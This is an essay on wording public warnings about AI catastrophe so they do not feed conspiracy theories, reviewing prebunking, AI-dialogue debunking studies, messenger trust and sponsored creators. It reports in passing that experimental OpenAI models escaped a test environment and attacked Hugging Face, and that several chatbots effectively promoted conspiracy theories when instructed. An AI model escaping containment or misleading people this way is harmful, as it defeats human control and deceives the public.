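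> In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The attack didn't threaten humanity, but it showed that AI systems can get past barriers built to hold them.

Engagious' focus groups are direct evidence that describing this attack makes catastrophe seem more plausible, at least to American conservatives, but they don't show whether it affects conspiracy belief.

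The sentence about experts claims an agreement that doesn't exist:

> Researchers disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey, the middle estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and some estimates were far higher. Nobody knows when it might happen. I would worry less if outside testers kept trying to make the strongest models break out and kept failing, even when the models couldn't tell they were being tested.

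Giving numbers with their source rests on analogy with the experiments on official statistics. Saying what would reduce the worry rests on judgment.

Finally, "nothing can stop it" is false as far as anyone knows, and gives people no reason to do anything:

> Congress could make companies report every escape and have the Department of Energy test the strongest models for dangers. That would help people find problems sooner, though it wouldn't make AI safe. You can ask your representative to vote for both measures.

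Engagious' groups provide direct evidence of participants' support for these two policies, but the idea that an efficacy statement makes the whole warning more persuasive is an analogy from health research.

Read in order, the replacements make a complete warning, but it is several times as long as the original and much less likely to spread. Engagious would also recommend beginning with a present harm, which this warning doesn't do. A speaker who already works on children's safety, for example, could begin with that, but one who doesn't care about the subject shouldn't pretend to.

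### Does careful wording hide the urgency?

Some campaigners think speakers already qualify their warnings too much. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so "loudly and often". On this view, listeners notice how a speaker feels, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief teaches them that it is shameful. They are more likely to take a speaker seriously who treats the threat as serious and obvious.

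This is based on experience rather than an experiment, but much of it is convincing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely but says only that "some researchers have raised concerns" is misleading people, and if they later learn what the speaker thinks, they may wonder what else the speaker was hiding. A speaker whose estimate is 70% should say so, and add that most researchers in the 2023 survey gave much lower estimates.

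Treating the danger as *obvious* is riskier. Most audiences don't find it obvious, and people with sensible doubts may feel that the speaker is trying to rush them past the argument. A speaker can state a belief calmly and directly while admitting that other informed people don't share it.

Nor does a warning have to be long to avoid suggesting a plot:

> AI companies are building systems that they may be unable to control, and those systems could kill everyone. The companies should stop until they know how to control them.

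These two sentences contain no probabilities, dates or survey results, and the request in them goes far beyond a reporting rule. But they are blunt about the danger and clear about who is responsible, without accusing anyone of wanting it to happen. If there is time for only one of the changes, the best choice is probably to make clear that the harm would be unintended, because this takes very few words and doesn't make the danger sound less urgent.

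## How should a conspiracy version of a warning be answered?

Some people will turn even a carefully worded warning into a story about a plot, which can be countered in at least three ways. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Debunking means correcting the claim afterwards, usually with the same facts for everyone. A tailored dialogue addresses the reasons that one particular believer gives.

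Tailored dialogue has the best evidence for people who already believe a conspiracy theory. But nearly all the evidence comes from conversations with AI chatbots, which people who suspect AI companies have an obvious reason to distrust.

### Before or after people hear the story

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Fewer than half of the 48 comparisons in those studies showed a change in belief.

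Prebunking lowered belief in conspiracy theories the most. Researchers typically gave people a weakened version of a theory with a rebuttal, then showed them the theory itself. A prebunk that corrected the theory's facts left people 1.3 standard deviations less convinced than a control group, and one that explained its faulty logic left them 0.9 less convinced. Ordinary factual counterarguments lowered belief by only 0.13 to 0.37 standard deviations.

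The real gap is probably smaller. The two largest effects came from a single study. The review's text counts all five prebunks as successful, but its table shows a slightly negative effect for one and a statistically insignificant effect for another. Nearly all the studies also measured beliefs straight afterwards. The main exception was a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience, which lowered conspiracy belief by about one standard deviation, but few people will take a course because of a disagreement about AI.

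More recent summaries are cautious about how well these methods work. *Fighting fire with fire* (2025), which takes a newer meta-analysis into account, calls the overall picture "modest and mixed". *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that prebunking made misinformation seem less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more when people received brief reminders. That is encouraging, but people can learn to distrust a false headline and still believe the conspiracy theory behind it.

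Debunking may work better than its reputation suggests. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of corrections to scientific misinformation and found an average effect of 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and conclude that corrections work.

A speaker could build a prebunk into an AI warning by adding, "Some people will tell you the companies want this to happen. Ask them how they know." But this would also introduce the idea of a plot to listeners who had never thought of it. A critic of AI safety groups could also weaken the prebunk with a single post telling their audience to expect it. In one of the studies that O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed, telling people in advance that somebody would try to inoculate them against a theory cancelled much of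 the inoculation's benefit.

Prebunking can also lead people to dismiss true claims. For example, anyone who told the public in 2023 to ignore rumours that OpenAI was silencing its former staff would have been wrong.

*Fighting fire with fire* studies an unusual kind of prebunk, which tells people about a plausible plot to spread conspiracy theories. Johnston's evidence doesn't show that anyone coordinated the September 2026 attacks on AI safety groups, so if a group were tempted to use this approach and called the attacks coordinated, it would be spreading a conspiracy theory itself.

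### Answering one person's reasons

Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may miss what convinced either of them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that this was why debunking so often failed. They tested the idea in two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory:

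1. Each participant described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it.
2. An OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. Some participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to argue against the theory by answering their evidence. The others discussed something unrelated with it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.
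4. Everyone rated the theory again.

The conversations averaged about eight minutes. In the original results, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. That is roughly a fifth of the starting level. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound.

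Belief fell by a fifth, but much of it remained. In the first experiment, 73% of the people who discussed their theory with the model still rated it at or above the midpoint of the scale afterward. The effect was smaller, though still present, among people who said the theory was extremely important to them.

In 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found that their analysis didn't apply the screening rules the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The three released corrected data that September, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 had complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The corrected summary still gives a fall of about 20% that lasted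 two months.

Other experiments make it unlikely that the result came from those errors. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it twice at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The dialogues reduced confidence in those claims more than simply telling people they were wrong. Adapting the argument to people's values worked no better than addressing the information they relied on.

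AI conspiracy theories are harder to answer than many others because they concern events that are still happening and companies that keep secrets. The closest test is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). It reports one experiment run days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another run after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, discussing the theory with a language model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about whether cats or dogs make better companions. A list of 15 checked facts lowered belief by only about 1 point compared with the same chat.

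Little was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the model relied less on facts than it did with older theories. It spent more time pointing out what nobody knew yet, asking questions and recommending credible sources. The researchers didn't vary these tactics, so we can't tell which helped. The effect didn't always carry over to later events. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to expect a cover-up of the second, but discussing Kirk's murder didn't reduce suspicion about a later church shooting.

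| Method | Usual fall in belief, in standard deviations | Evidence that it lasts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | 0.4 to 1.3, with one slightly negative result | A week or more for misinformation in general, longer with reminders | Opponents can cancel it by warning people first |
| Standard factual counterarguments | 0.1 to 0.4 | Very little | They can introduce the theory to new people |
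| AI dialogue about established theories | 0.5 to 1.2 | Two months | The same method can promote a false theory |
| AI dialogue about recent events | About 0.4 | Mixed | The AI may get new facts wrong |

These figures are only roughly comparable. In the Trump experiment, a fall of 7 points equalled 0.38 standard deviations for people's own theories but 0.27 for a general question about a cover-up, because answers to the general question varied more. The 2024 experiments included only people who already leaned towards their theory, so their answers varied less and the effects look larger.

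### Chatbots that argue for the theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a chatbot to argue either for it or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with safeguards, had similar effects. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior and was 99% sure after talking to the chatbot. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered this to 10%.

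A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly changed how well it debunked them. Of four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted them very effectively. Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

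Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly because it could arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Conspiracy stories about AI, such as the Natural News article about data centers, often do the same. A fact-check would confirm much of that article, so a useful answer has to address the inference from those facts to a plan for extermination.

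### Using AI to answer suspicion about AI

If someone thinks OpenAI is hiding a plan to harm people and asks ChatGPT about it, any denial comes from the accused company's own product. A rival company's chatbot is slightly better, but it won't reassure someone who believes that one group runs them all. None of the dialogue experiments focused on theories about AI, so we don't know how well the method works on those theories. In the 2024 experiments, the estimated fall in belief among people with very little trust in AI was around 10 points, which is smaller than average but still useful. But those people were discussing other subjects, and doubting a chatbot's reliability is different from thinking it is part of the plot.

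Chatbots also make mistakes that a suspicious person would remember. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly insisted that nobody had murdered Kirk. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which users kept repeating a false statement. Between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed it, depending on the model. A believer who keeps pushing could therefore get a "confession" and post a screenshot.

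Chatbots' safeguards against conspiracy theories are uneven. In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2026). They concluded that companies had concentrated on preventing racist answers and on a few sensitive subjects such as 9/11. Those models are old now, but a new theory about an AI company could still be one that a chatbot's developers haven't prepared for.

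We also shouldn't count it as a success if people trust the chatbot more. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong".

The method may not need an AI messenger. *Just the facts* (2025) compared eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Based on such tests, Costello, Rabb and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to relevant facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversation also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. ScienceUpFirst interprets this as evidence that a compelling message matters most. A well-prepared person could presumably do what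 the chatbot did, although few people can remember as many facts.

No one should take that experiment as a reason to pass off a chatbot as a person. If believers found out, they would have a real example of an AI secretly manipulating people. It would be better for a person to search for evidence with AI, check what it finds, and reply in their own name with documents the believer can read without AI.

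### Calling it a conspiracy theory

Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" may not make people believe it less, though people often use the phrase as a rebuttal. Michael Wood tested this in 2016 by comparing people who saw claims described as "conspiracy theories" with people who saw them under more neutral names. O'Mahony and colleagues report that the differences in belief were between −0.1 and 0.07 standard deviations, and that none was statistically significant.

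Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton found in *Is the label 'conspiracy theory' a cause or a consequence of disbelief in alternative narratives?* (2022) that people were more likely to use the label for claims they already disbelieved. Calling a claim a conspiracy theory didn't make it less believable.

It can also do harm by being too broad, as it was in the Lancet statement. "I don't see evidence that they planned this" is more precise, and the speaker won't have to take it back if some smaller part of the story turns out to be true.

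### Why reassurance can backfire on a true warning

In a 2023 RAND commentary, Yeung recommended acting before AI conspiracy theories take hold. Some of his advice is good for any subject, such as explaining what data a system collects and who collects it, and warning people when they meet a false claim. He also advised developers to prevent undue harm and tell the public what they are doing.

The problem is the stories he suggested telling. One is that AI is becoming accessible to everyone, like the personal computer. Plenty of people can use a chatbot, but a few companies still decide whether to train the most capable systems, and the catastrophe warnings are about those decisions. Another is that algorithms are "a mere reflection of ourselves", showing us what we want to see. This leaves out the companies' choices, and it is hard to say whose wishes OpenAI's models reflected when they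 attacked Hugging Face.

Yeung also wanted messages to emphasise broad scientific agreement. Scientists have no such agreement about the chance of extinction, but a speaker can report narrower agreement. For example, most researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

He also wanted campaigns to calm the emotions that conspiracy beliefs stir up. If someone is afraid because AI might escape control and because they think executives want it to, a truthful answer can remove only the second reason for fear. An organisation that warned of extinction and then told worried people that AI was just like a home computer would seem to be lying in one of those statements. In vaccine experiments by Petersen and colleagues, vague reassurance also lowered trust.

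Yeung was writing about many uses of AI, including facial recognition and chatbot therapists, and his stories suit some of those better. Still, the commentary ends by joking that AI might become self-aware and take over, "proving all the conspiracy believers correct". But if AI escaped from people who were trying to control it, those who had blamed a secret plan would still be wrong, and the people who had warned of an accident would be right.

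### A reply to "AI is being built to get rid of us"

The first thing to find out is what the person means by "get rid of us". If they mean our jobs, the intention is often real and public, because companies openly sell AI to replace human labour, and the argument should be about whether that is acceptable. Suppose they mean killing people. A reply could go like this:

> A lot of that is true. Some AI companies say they want to build machines far more capable than people. Several of their leaders have said this could end in human extinction, and they're still doing it. In July, OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test and attacked another company. I think you're right to be angry about the risk. But I don't agree that killing us is the purpose. The companies are racing for money and power, and each is afraid that someone else will get there first, which is enough to explain why they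 take the risk. If it goes as badly as they say it could, they and their families will die too. People have given up fortunes to leave these companies and warn the rest of us, and I don't know of any who described a plan to kill everyone. I can't see what the companies say in private, and OpenAI has kept secrets before. An internal document or a witness would change my mind. I also don't know whether anyone will learn to control these systems in time. What makes you think it's deliberate?

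The first paragraph concedes what is true, including the part that makes the companies look bad. The second identifies the claim about purpose as the unsupported step and gives evidence against it. The last acknowledges what remains unknown. Its closing question matters because the successful dialogues addressed each person's own evidence, while this reply is based on a guess about what that evidence is.

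No experiment has tested this reply. The dialogue studies support using specific facts, and the Trump experiment suggests that admitting ignorance doesn't stop a conversation from working. The friendly tone is mostly a matter of judgment. In a study that O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed, ridiculing believers lowered belief slightly more (0.11 to 0.20) than appealing to empathy (0.05 to 0.10), and factual arguments did better than either. But that study measured only belief. Trauthig, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship* that conspiracy theorising can give people who feel marginalised a community and a sense of power. Ridiculing someone for asking about AI gives them another reason to seek out such a community.

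A well-informed believer may answer that some people in AI welcome our replacement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity. It is best to admit this at once, and it would be careless to claim that "nobody in AI wants this." But Sutton spoke in public, so his view isn't a secret, and one scientist's view of the long-term future isn't evidence that companies are planning to kill anyone.

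The reply would be useless to someone who thinks the danger is a hoax. That person is right that companies can profit from frightening people, but the claim that companies invented the danger is unsupported. The best evidence against it is the survey of experts from 2012 and 2013.

### When to say nothing

Rebutting a conspiracy story publicly also spreads it. In one of the vaccine experiments in O'Mahony and colleagues' review, people who read arguments for a conspiracy theory ended up 0.66 standard deviations more convinced of it than a control group. If a post about an AI plot has reached fifty people, an organisation that rebuts it to an audience of half a million may create more believers than it dissuades. It makes more sense to reply privately, or to wait until journalists or the public ask about it.

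Silence is better than a denial that the speaker can't support. If someone alleges that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, an outside campaigner usually doesn't know whether it has. The company can answer by publishing the result. A campaigner who rushes to defend the company will look like an accomplice if the allegation turns out to be true.

Knowing when to give up on one person is harder. Asking what evidence would make them less sure is a better test than how strongly they believe. In the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, the Republicans who were surest of election fraud changed their minds the most. But if the person answers that any such evidence would be fake, more facts probably won't help, although a short reply may still be worth writing for other readers.

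A story that accuses a named person or tells people where to find them needs a quick answer, even if answering spreads the story a little. O'Leary took back his accusations in Utah only after the people he had accused sent him a legal demand.

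## Who should deliver the warning?

Most people can't test an advanced AI system themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust whoever warns them about it. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* makes the same point about science in general, where people rarely see the data behind a finding.

Psychologists divide *source credibility* into two judgments, whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth (competence) and whether the speaker would tell it (honesty). Listeners who doubt the speaker's competence will probably think the warning is mistaken, but those who doubt the speaker's honesty have to wonder about the motive behind it, which can easily lead them to suspect a plot.

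People who speak against their own interest can seem more honest, because they lack the most obvious motive for lying. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments for stricter or more lenient courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for leniency, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stricter courts. The political scientist Adam Berinsky later found a similar effect when he studied the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels". A denial from a Republican, who had a political reason to let the rumour spread, could make people in both parties more willing to reject it.

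This works only if listeners agree on the speaker's interest. They agree about what a criminal wants from the courts, but they may disagree about what Amodei wants when he asks for slower AI development. One listener sees him giving up sales, and another sees the head of a leading company asking the government to hold back his rivals.

### Whom Americans trust about AI

Most surveys measure whom people trust to govern or use AI, not whose warnings they would believe. The closest to measuring the latter is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its call for a ban on superintelligence. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

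One in five respondents trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. So the people most ready to believe in the danger are also the most likely to have no one they trust to explain it, which leaves room for a conspiracy theorist to do so.

Fathom (2025), which promotes independent checks on AI, asked about governing the technology. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked people to choose between a company chief and their member of Congress, and 40% weren't sure. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scored each group by the share of people who trust it to use AI responsibly minus the share who distrust it. For clergy, the best available figure is Gallup's 2024 rating of their honesty and ethics, which is not about AI.

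| Possible messenger | Result | Subject of the question | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% trust them | Governing AI | Fathom |
| Technology companies | 50% trust them | Governing AI | Fathom |
| Federal government | 35% trust it | Governing AI | Fathom |
| Own member of Congress | 34% prefer their judgment | Regulating AI | Washington AI Network |
| AI company chief | 26% prefer their judgment | Regulating AI | Washington AI Network |
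| Schools and universities | −3 points | Using AI responsibly | Morning Consult |
| News organisations | −22 points | Using AI responsibly | Morning Consult |
| Clergy | 30% rate them highly | Honesty in general | Gallup |

Poll results on trust depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies, but in a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it. Independent experts are the most trusted group in the polls that include them. People may trust individual journalists more than news organisations, since independent technology journalists ranked near the top of one list and news organisations near the bottom of another.

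"Scientist" isn't always a safe label, either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated AI scientists worse than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Someone who holds that view might still listen to an AI scientist who agrees with it. The study also found that political ideology predicted opinions of AI science much less strongly than opinions of climate science. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in October 2025 that 84% to 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society, although the parties differed on whether scientists have the public's interests in mind.

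### What each messenger brings, and what people suspect

Academics without company ties start from the best position. The obvious example is Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who spoke for the 2025 statement on superintelligence and had no product to sell. But critics can find a motive for academics too. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes AI safety experts as "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and compares them to the people who advised social networks on disinformation. It objects that the head of METR has argued for open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Views about borders have no bearing on whether METR tested a model properly. The federal money is fair to mention, but it's weak grounds for suspecting a plot to spread alarm, since the president calls the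 alarm a hoax.

Academics often worry that taking a position will damage their reputation for neutrality. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing 1,235 Americans a Facebook post from a fictional climate scientist. Calling for action on climate change in general did no measurable harm to his credibility, and the only specific recommendation that did was to build more nuclear power plants. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* adds that people sometimes infer a scientist's politics from which risks the scientist talks about. An AI researcher can probably ask for safety testing without losing much credibility, but should expect to lose more by backing a particular party's bill.

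Company chiefs have the most inside knowledge, but their honesty is also the most open to doubt. A column in TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, listed Musk's and Amodei's estimates of the risk of catastrophe and compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted." The Daily Wire asked why a company planning an enormous share sale would say on national television that its product might eliminate humanity. Vice President Vance also doubted the chiefs' calls for regulation, according to The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026).

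A general warning from the chief of an AI company can also serve as advertising. A chief would be more convincing reporting that a particular safeguard had failed, because that doesn't flatter the company. Chiefs are probably more useful when they report their own companies' failures than when they tell the public to be afraid.

Departing employees avoid much of this, since they know the company and have given something up. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, current staff backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, so saying this went against his interest at least as much as Coxon's posts went against Coxon's. Fortune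 (2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called the account "broadly accurate".

Critics complained that Coxon hadn't revealed anything. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" without "actual proof and receipts", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either of the companies he had worked for (both quoted in Fortune, 2026). They have a point, because Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says but can't show that he's right. His colleagues' agreement is no substitute for documents either. Vagueness also encourages people to guess what he is leaving out. A former employee who can't publish documents could at least say which claims are based on what they saw and which are their own forecasts.

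Joining a campaign soon after resigning makes it easier for critics to portray the resignation as a campaign launch, even though there is nothing sinister about wanting to campaign about something you think might kill everyone. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, organisers had billed Coxon to appear at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

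Religious leaders have little technical expertise, but they can speak about what people owe one another, and they have regular audiences who wouldn't read an AI researcher's posts. Days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution. Evangelical leaders have also spoken about AI. Johnnie Moore, who signed the superintelligence statement, distinguished useful AI tools from "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", much as a researcher would.

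But clergy bring their own politics. Moore has advised Trump, and in 2025 he chaired the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, whose work was bitterly disputed. Some Christians also expect a world government led by the Antichrist, so a pastor's call for a global ban on AI may alarm them more than AI does. A pastor who knows the congregation is better placed to address that fear than a visiting scientist.

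Politicians can act on a warning as well as repeat it. The British non-profit ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it built a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The group is describing its own success, but the lawmakers' support is public. However, politicians tend to attack each other while delivering the warning. At a September 2026 rally that was meant to unite left and right, Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Trump's supporters were unlikely to hear the rest of the speech as neutral advice.

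### Paying online creators

ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode ControlAI sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, which also describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

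View counts measure reach, not how long people watched, whether they believed the video or whether they came away suspecting a plot. A popular channel's regular viewers would also have watched whatever it posted that day. Still, a video can't persuade people who haven't seen it, and the gap between 8,000 and 1.8 million views is so large that the creators must have added a lot of viewers.

Hank Green, who runs SciShow, doesn't fully share his sponsor's view. He told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions. That should count in his favour, since a hired mouthpiece would be unlikely to say it. But a blogger at fromjason.xyz, who had watched one of Green's AI videos three times and noted his sources, described this kind of talk as "an obvious regulatory-capture strategy" on behalf of a few billionaires.

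The suspicion has some basis, because some sponsors do want to control what creators say. In September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video that a lobbying firm had offered her money to tell viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), the firm wouldn't say who was paying and had already scripted which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. By the next day Watts Up With That, a website that disputes climate science, had repeated the story in Worrall's *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (2026).

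Hossenfelder said that people were paying for optimism about AI too. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president. Model Republic is on the safety side of this argument, and Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, treats the payments as alleged. However, the investigation's data are public.

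The obvious remedy is for creators to disclose who pays them, but this may make audiences think less of them. In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues combined many studies of sponsored content on other subjects and found that disclosure helped people recognise advertising but also lowered their opinion of the source and the brand.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing made some allowance for the bias, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was not disclosed.

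None of these experiments involved warnings about AI or measured conspiracy belief, but they do suggest that a line saying "sponsored by ControlAI" isn't enough. Viewers most need to know whether the sponsor could change the script. Creators should turn down a job that doesn't leave them in control of it, as Hossenfelder did, and otherwise tell viewers that they kept control. Disclosing a payment will lose some viewers' trust, but hiding it will probably lose far more if the audience finds out later.

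### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the first to sign, along with Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry, and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

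The Statement on Superintelligence accuses nobody. Signatories only have to agree that superintelligence should be delayed, so people can sign because they fear extinction, unemployment, blasphemy or the power of billionaires. This made such a wide coalition possible. Steve Bannon's signature is evidence that concern about AI isn't confined to one party, but not that AI could escape human control, because he has no special knowledge of the subject.

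Signatories as different as Prince Harry, Rice and Beck make it harder to believe that a single hidden interest is behind the warning. Someone determined to find one could point out that the same institute organised the whole list, but it did so in public.

The campaign around the statement was less careful than the statement itself. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from the accompanying poll, in which only 5% supported the current unregulated development, but the other 95% included people who were unsure. In the same poll, Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought into" continued development of superhuman AI under current conditions. The poll also found that 64% wanted to wait until superintelligence was safe, a result strong enough to cite without exaggeration.

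### What allies bring with them

The argument for recruiting people like Bannon and Beck is that they might reach conservatives who listen to them but not to experts. In the same poll, 29% of conservatives trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and warnings credited to company chiefs failed to convince the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups. Sophia Pink and colleagues found support for this argument in 2021, when they showed unvaccinated Republicans endorsements of the Covid-19 vaccine. Those who saw Trump and other Republicans recommend it were 7% more willing to be vaccinated than those who saw Democrats do so.

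A trusted ally can also argue against a conspiracy story more credibly than an outsider can. If Bannon told his audience that AI executives were reckless but weren't plotting to kill anyone, he would be contradicting something many of his listeners might like to believe, and they would have more reason to listen to him than to Bengio.

Followers of Steve Bannon or Glenn Beck may fit AI into what they have already heard from him. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution examined more than 36,000 episodes of political podcasts in 2023, and Bannon's *War Room* had the highest share with false or unsupported claims, at almost 20%. Beck co-wrote a book in 2022 that treats the Great Reset as a plan for a new kind of fascism. A scientist whose name appears beside theirs makes it a little easier for their followers to think that science supports the men's other claims, and for everyone else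 to think that the warning belongs with those claims.

Nobody has measured how large either effect is for AI, and the opinion polls are only weak evidence. In YouGov's surveys, concern about extinction rose sharply among liberals after 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives, even though Bannon and Beck had joined in the warnings by 2026. Their support evidently didn't prevent a gap from opening, but Trump was on the other side, and conservative concern might have fallen without Bannon and Beck.

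The form of an alliance matters more than who is in it. People who sign a joint statement commit only to its text, and a scientist can say so if a fellow signatory later makes a wild claim. Sharing a stage is riskier, because nobody knows what the next speaker will say. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes a rally in September 2026 where Sanders asked for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke after him, wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

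Their open disagreement about China was useful, since people running a secret plan together would presumably have settled that beforehand. The line about oligarchs was more awkward. It can be an ordinary complaint about rich people's power, and Sanders says similar things, but it shifts the audience's attention from AI that nobody controls to people with too much power. Organisations can also endorse a shared text without their leaders appearing together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for example, has backing from trade unions, Christian and interfaith groups, and ControlAI.

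### Appearing on a conspiracist's programme

Whether to be a guest on a programme that promotes conspiracy theories is a difficult choice. The host controls the questions and often the editing, but the guest reaches an audience that may never hear the warning from anyone else who rejects the conspiracy theory. A long interview also leaves time to explain why companies would race toward something dangerous, which rarely fits in a news report.

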